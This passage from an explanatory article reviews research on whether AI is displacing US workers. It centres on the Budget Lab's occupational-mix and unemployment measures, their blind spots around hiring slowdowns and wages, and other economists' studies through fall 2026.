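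There is some evidence that this is happening. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed study, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found lower employment among young workers in exposed occupations. The cause was mainly that fewer people were moving into these jobs directly from outside the workforce, rather than layoffs, and the effect on the national unemployment rate was slight. This would reconcile much of the Stanford result with Eckhardt and Goldschlag's, because young people in general can be doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI while those hoping to enter exposed occupations have an additional problem.

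Gimbel, Chandar and Goldschlag discussed the evidence on 10 March 2026 at an event that the Budget Lab hosted with two other research groups. Their views sound closer in The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) than their studies might suggest. Chandar said AI's overall effect on the labor market was "quite small", but that its effect on particular groups, such as entry-level workers in exposed jobs, was less certain. Goldschlag was not sure that economists' tools and data were adequate.

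Gimbel said that people were expecting "both too much of the technology and of the data". Adoption takes time, and broad categories can hide large differences in how similar people and firms use AI. If half the companies that employ junior accountants have automated their work and the other half have barely started, an average for the occupation will understate what is happening at the first half. This is as much a reason to distrust confident claims about AI layoffs as to take little comfort from a survey that finds no effect on young workers, especially the Current Population Survey, which includes few of them in each occupation.

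## What evidence would change her mind?

In February 2026 Gimbel told Rogelberg what signs she would expect if AI were causing large job losses. The mix of occupations would change massively, and people whose last jobs were highly exposed to AI would stay unemployed for longer. The third sign, which she gave on Bloomberg television in March, is job losses concentrated in a few sectors where AI is an obvious possible cause.

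She put no number on any of these, so people could disagree about how much change would count. The Budget Lab's comparisons with earlier periods give some idea of what would be unusual.

### How the Budget Lab measures the signals

The lab starts with the share of workers in each occupation, from the Current Population Survey. To express the change between two dates as one number, it uses a dissimilarity index. This adds up the changes in every occupation's share, counting falls as positive numbers, and halves the total:

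D = ½ × Σ |later share − earlier share|

Suppose an economy has three occupations, with 50%, 30% and 20% of its workers, and a few years later the shares are 45%, 30% and 25%. The changes are 5, 0 and 5 points, and the index is half their sum, or 5 points. This means five workers in every hundred would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. The formula halves the sum because it counts each of those workers twice, as a loss to one occupation and a gain to another.

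The lab also sorts occupations by AI exposure and checks whether the share of workers in highly exposed jobs is falling. For unemployed people, it looks at how exposed their previous jobs were and how long they have been out of work.

One advantage of the index over these other measures is that it does not need exposure scores. If AI eliminated half of all pharmacists' jobs, the index would rise even if every economist had ranked pharmacists as safe.

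But it can also miss serious job losses. Imagine that the three occupations have 500, 300 and 200 workers, and each loses a tenth of them, leaving 450, 270 and 180. A hundred people have lost their jobs, but the shares are still 50%, 30% and 20%, so the index is zero. And an occupation with 1% of all workers could lose half of them and raise the index by only about half a point. Molly Kinder, Gimbel's co-author, told Roytburg that their analysis "can tell if the house is on fire" but would miss a fire on the kitchen stove, and gave the example of a translator who is out of work.

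The index also can't identify causes. Gimbel told Roytburg that the biggest forces in the labor market were a slowing economy, an aging population and a decline in immigration. All of these change the occupational mix. An aging population needs more home health aides, for example, whatever happens with AI.

A high reading isn't necessarily bad news. Jed Kolko, an economist and former Commerce Department official, points out in a research review for Brookings that the mix of jobs changed more in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s than it has recently. Workers were leaving farms for factories and later for offices, and many of them ended up better paid.

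### A year of results

The first results came out in October 2025. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the mix of occupations had changed marginally faster since the release of ChatGPT than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT, so AI was probably not the main cause. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs had not risen.

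By February 2026 the pace of change had not increased enough to suggest a large shift, and people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed longer than before. In March Gimbel said the index still showed nothing unusual. According to EconoTimes, the 14 October 2026 update found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and changes in the occupational mix had not clearly followed the arrival of AI.

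Other economists have found similar results in unemployment data. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told a Stanford conference in March that unemployment was edging up in the most exposed occupations, "but much more slowly than it is rising for everyone else", according to SIEPR.

These results are good evidence that AI had not transformed the US labor market by the fall of 2026. They are much weaker evidence about what happens next, partly because employers have not had to cut costs in a recession since AI tools became useful.

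### Why a recession is the next test

Gimbel told Rogelberg that a recession would be AI's next big test in the labor market, because she expects one to speed up adoption. A company that is doing well can buy AI tools and keep its staff. Layoffs are unpleasant, severance costs money, and the tools may not work. When sales collapse, the company has to cut staff anyway, so its managers have a strong reason to find out how much of the work AI can do.

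Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second-ranking official, made a similar argument in 2024, warning policymakers that a lack of visible effects "doesn't mean you won't see an abrupt shift in a recession" (Fortune, 2024).

That test had not come by the fall of 2026. Berger (2026) reported in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that in late September, new claims for unemployment benefits were below 200,000 for the second week in a row, and layoffs were even lower than in the first half of the year. Job postings on Indeed had risen above their level of a year earlier for the first time in almost four years. Berger called this "Recovery, maybe, but definitely not a boom."

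When a recession comes, AI's effect on jobs may be hard to identify, because unemployment rises in every recession. Looking at who loses their jobs would help. Recessions usually hit builders and factory workers harder than office workers, so one that hit office jobs exposed to AI hardest would suggest that AI was a cause, unless the recession had started in an industry such as finance or software.

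The recovery would probably be more informative. If companies' output returned to its old level but they did not refill the office jobs they had cut, it would be difficult to blame weak demand for the missing jobs. But this evidence might not arrive until a year or two after the layoffs, which is late for anyone hoping to use the data as a warning.

### How many jobs could disappear unnoticed?

In a March 2026 paper for Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30% whose tasks hardly ever appear in Claude's usage data. They estimated that unemployment in the first group would have to rise by roughly one percentage point relative to the second for them to detect it. They thank Gimbel, among other economists, for comments on earlier versions.

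A quarter of the US labor force is a little over 40 million people, so AI could put about 400,000 of them out of work before this method would reliably detect the losses. That would raise the national unemployment rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Larger losses would be easy to see. Massenkoff and McCrory think their method would detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers rises from 3% to 6%. If employers laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, unemployment among the most exposed quarter would reach 43% and the national rate would rise from 4% to 13%. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment implies job losses on that scale, which people would notice without a sophisticated method.

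Whether the warning would come too late depends on how fast people lose their jobs. Suppose unemployment rose steadily from 4.2% to 10% over two years, and all the newly unemployed came from the quarter of workers most exposed to AI. Unemployment in that group would rise by about one point a month. Monthly figures are noisy, but economists would probably see the change within a few months. By then, more than a million people would have lost their jobs, and Congress might take much longer to agree on help for them.

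A slower or more even decline would be harder to detect. Massenkoff and McCrory say that if unemployment rose in parallel for all workers, they would not attribute it to AI, because AI still leaves many tasks unaffected. This is reasonable for AI's direct effects. But laid-off accountants will also apply for jobs in shops and restaurants, where they compete with people whose work has little exposure to AI. Unemployment could then rise among both more and less exposed workers, and the gap between them would understate AI's effect.

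### Jobs that people never get

All of Gimbel's signals are better at detecting when people lose their jobs than when employers stop hiring, which is the pattern Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in payroll records.

Massenkoff and McCrory also found signs of this in the Current Population Survey. About 2% of workers aged 22 to 25 start a new job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that rate has been stable. They have started jobs in the most exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate since the release of ChatGPT than in 2022. The result is barely statistically significant, and some of these young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

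Older workers may still be having more trouble changing jobs. Ahn and Carollo's *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026) found that since large language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for other groups. Someone who wants to leave a job but can't find another stays employed in the same occupation, so neither the occupational mix nor unemployment changes, but that person may miss the raise that often comes with a new job.

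Many jobs could be missing without the dissimilarity index changing much. In November Irwin and Brown reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the 2005–19 trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. With roughly 160 million jobs in total, that shift would lower the white-collar share by a little less than one percentage point and, on its own, raise the index by the same amount.

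The estimate assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap. But they also found that entry-level jobs made up a 3% to 8% smaller share of postings than usual in industries that use AI widely, with almost no change in the wider economy.

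If so many office jobs were missing because of AI, recent graduates would probably be among the first to suffer. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, reasoning that this might be the first year in which enough companies used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees.

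They also counted people who said they wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment. This added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, which still showed no significant increase in 2026. The result partly answers the complaint that official unemployment leaves out discouraged graduates, and it supports Gimbel. It does not show whether the graduates who found work got the kind of job they had trained for.

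### Lower pay

None of Gimbel's signals concerns wages, but AI could lower pay without putting people out of work. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations where people use Claude heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. They suggest that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

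The 6.7% figure is ambiguous, but Edlich and Slok seem to mean that pay is 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, which is about $4,800 each, or 6.7% of a salary of around $72,000. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) instead gives the gap as 6.7 percentage points of wage growth. If wage growth were 6.7% slower, a 2% raise would become 1.87%, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

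There are good reasons to doubt this estimate, though an effect that large would matter a great deal. The estimated decline in pay is 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, with no significant effect on top earners. It is hard to believe that AI cut service workers' pay by almost a quarter in about two years without affecting their employment. Something else was probably happening in those occupations. Edlich and Slok also acknowledge that records of chatbot use tend to overstate general activities such as editing and programming, which makes it harder to tell whose work AI is changing.

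By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and found, in the November 2025 version of their study, that employers had adjusted mainly through employment, with less change in pay. Ahn and Carollo give Apollo's result some support, since they find that AI's positive effect on wage growth became much weaker after large language models arrived. The evidence on wages is still too mixed to show that Gimbel is missing a large harm, but her measures would not reveal one if it existed.

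People can also lose pay when they have to change jobs. If a chatbot takes over the work of a call center in Ohio and one of the staff finds a worse-paid job in sales, that person will still be counted as employed in the Budget Lab's figures, and the occupational mix will change very slightly. If an American company replaces a call center in Manila with a chatbot, none of the workers there will appear in the figures, because the Current Population Survey covers only US households.

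### Gimbel's own doubts about the data

Gimbel acknowledges some of these limits. When Charter asked her about the conflicting studies, she said the exposure scores that the Budget Lab uses had "probably not" perfectly identified the jobs AI would affect. If the scores are wrong, some people who lose their jobs to AI will be in the group that researchers treat as unaffected, and the comparison between the groups will understate AI's effect.

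Kolko has the same concern. He notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure to AI but low on current use of it, and that exposure measures also conflict with one another.

Gimbel also told Charter that no analysis of this kind accounts for the new jobs or industries that AI may create, "because they simply can't". This omission could instead make the outlook for workers seem worse than it is.

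In a Brookings article, her co-authors ask all the major AI companies to publish data on how individuals and businesses use their products. Such data might give an earlier warning than employment figures. In the figures that Anthropic had released by October 2025, about half of the use of its Claude chatbot was helping people with their work. Among businesses that had connected Claude to their own software, 77% of the tasks were automation. Kinder and Gimbel both told Roytburg that they expect real displacement to come from this kind of business automation, when companies redesign their work around AI. If it increased rapidly among, say, insurance companies, economists would know to look there before anyone had lost a job.

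Gimbel's whole approach depends on a government survey that people can trust, so the official statistics also need protecting. Berger warned in September that the risk of political tampering with the US statistical agencies was slowly growing.

Kolko reaches conclusions close to hers. He thinks it is premature to claim that AI is already harming particular groups of workers, and says readers should be skeptical of even the most robust findings about the present. AI is improving so quickly that a correct result about today's models could soon be obsolete. This also applies to findings of no effect, including the Budget Lab's.

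Gimbel's view of AI's current effect on jobs does not seem to have changed since June 2026. In its October analysis, the lab reached essentially the same conclusion as in its first study a year earlier. Her emphasis had changed before June, however. In October 2025 she was telling people to "take a deep breath", but by February 2026 she was objecting to those who used her work to reassure workers.
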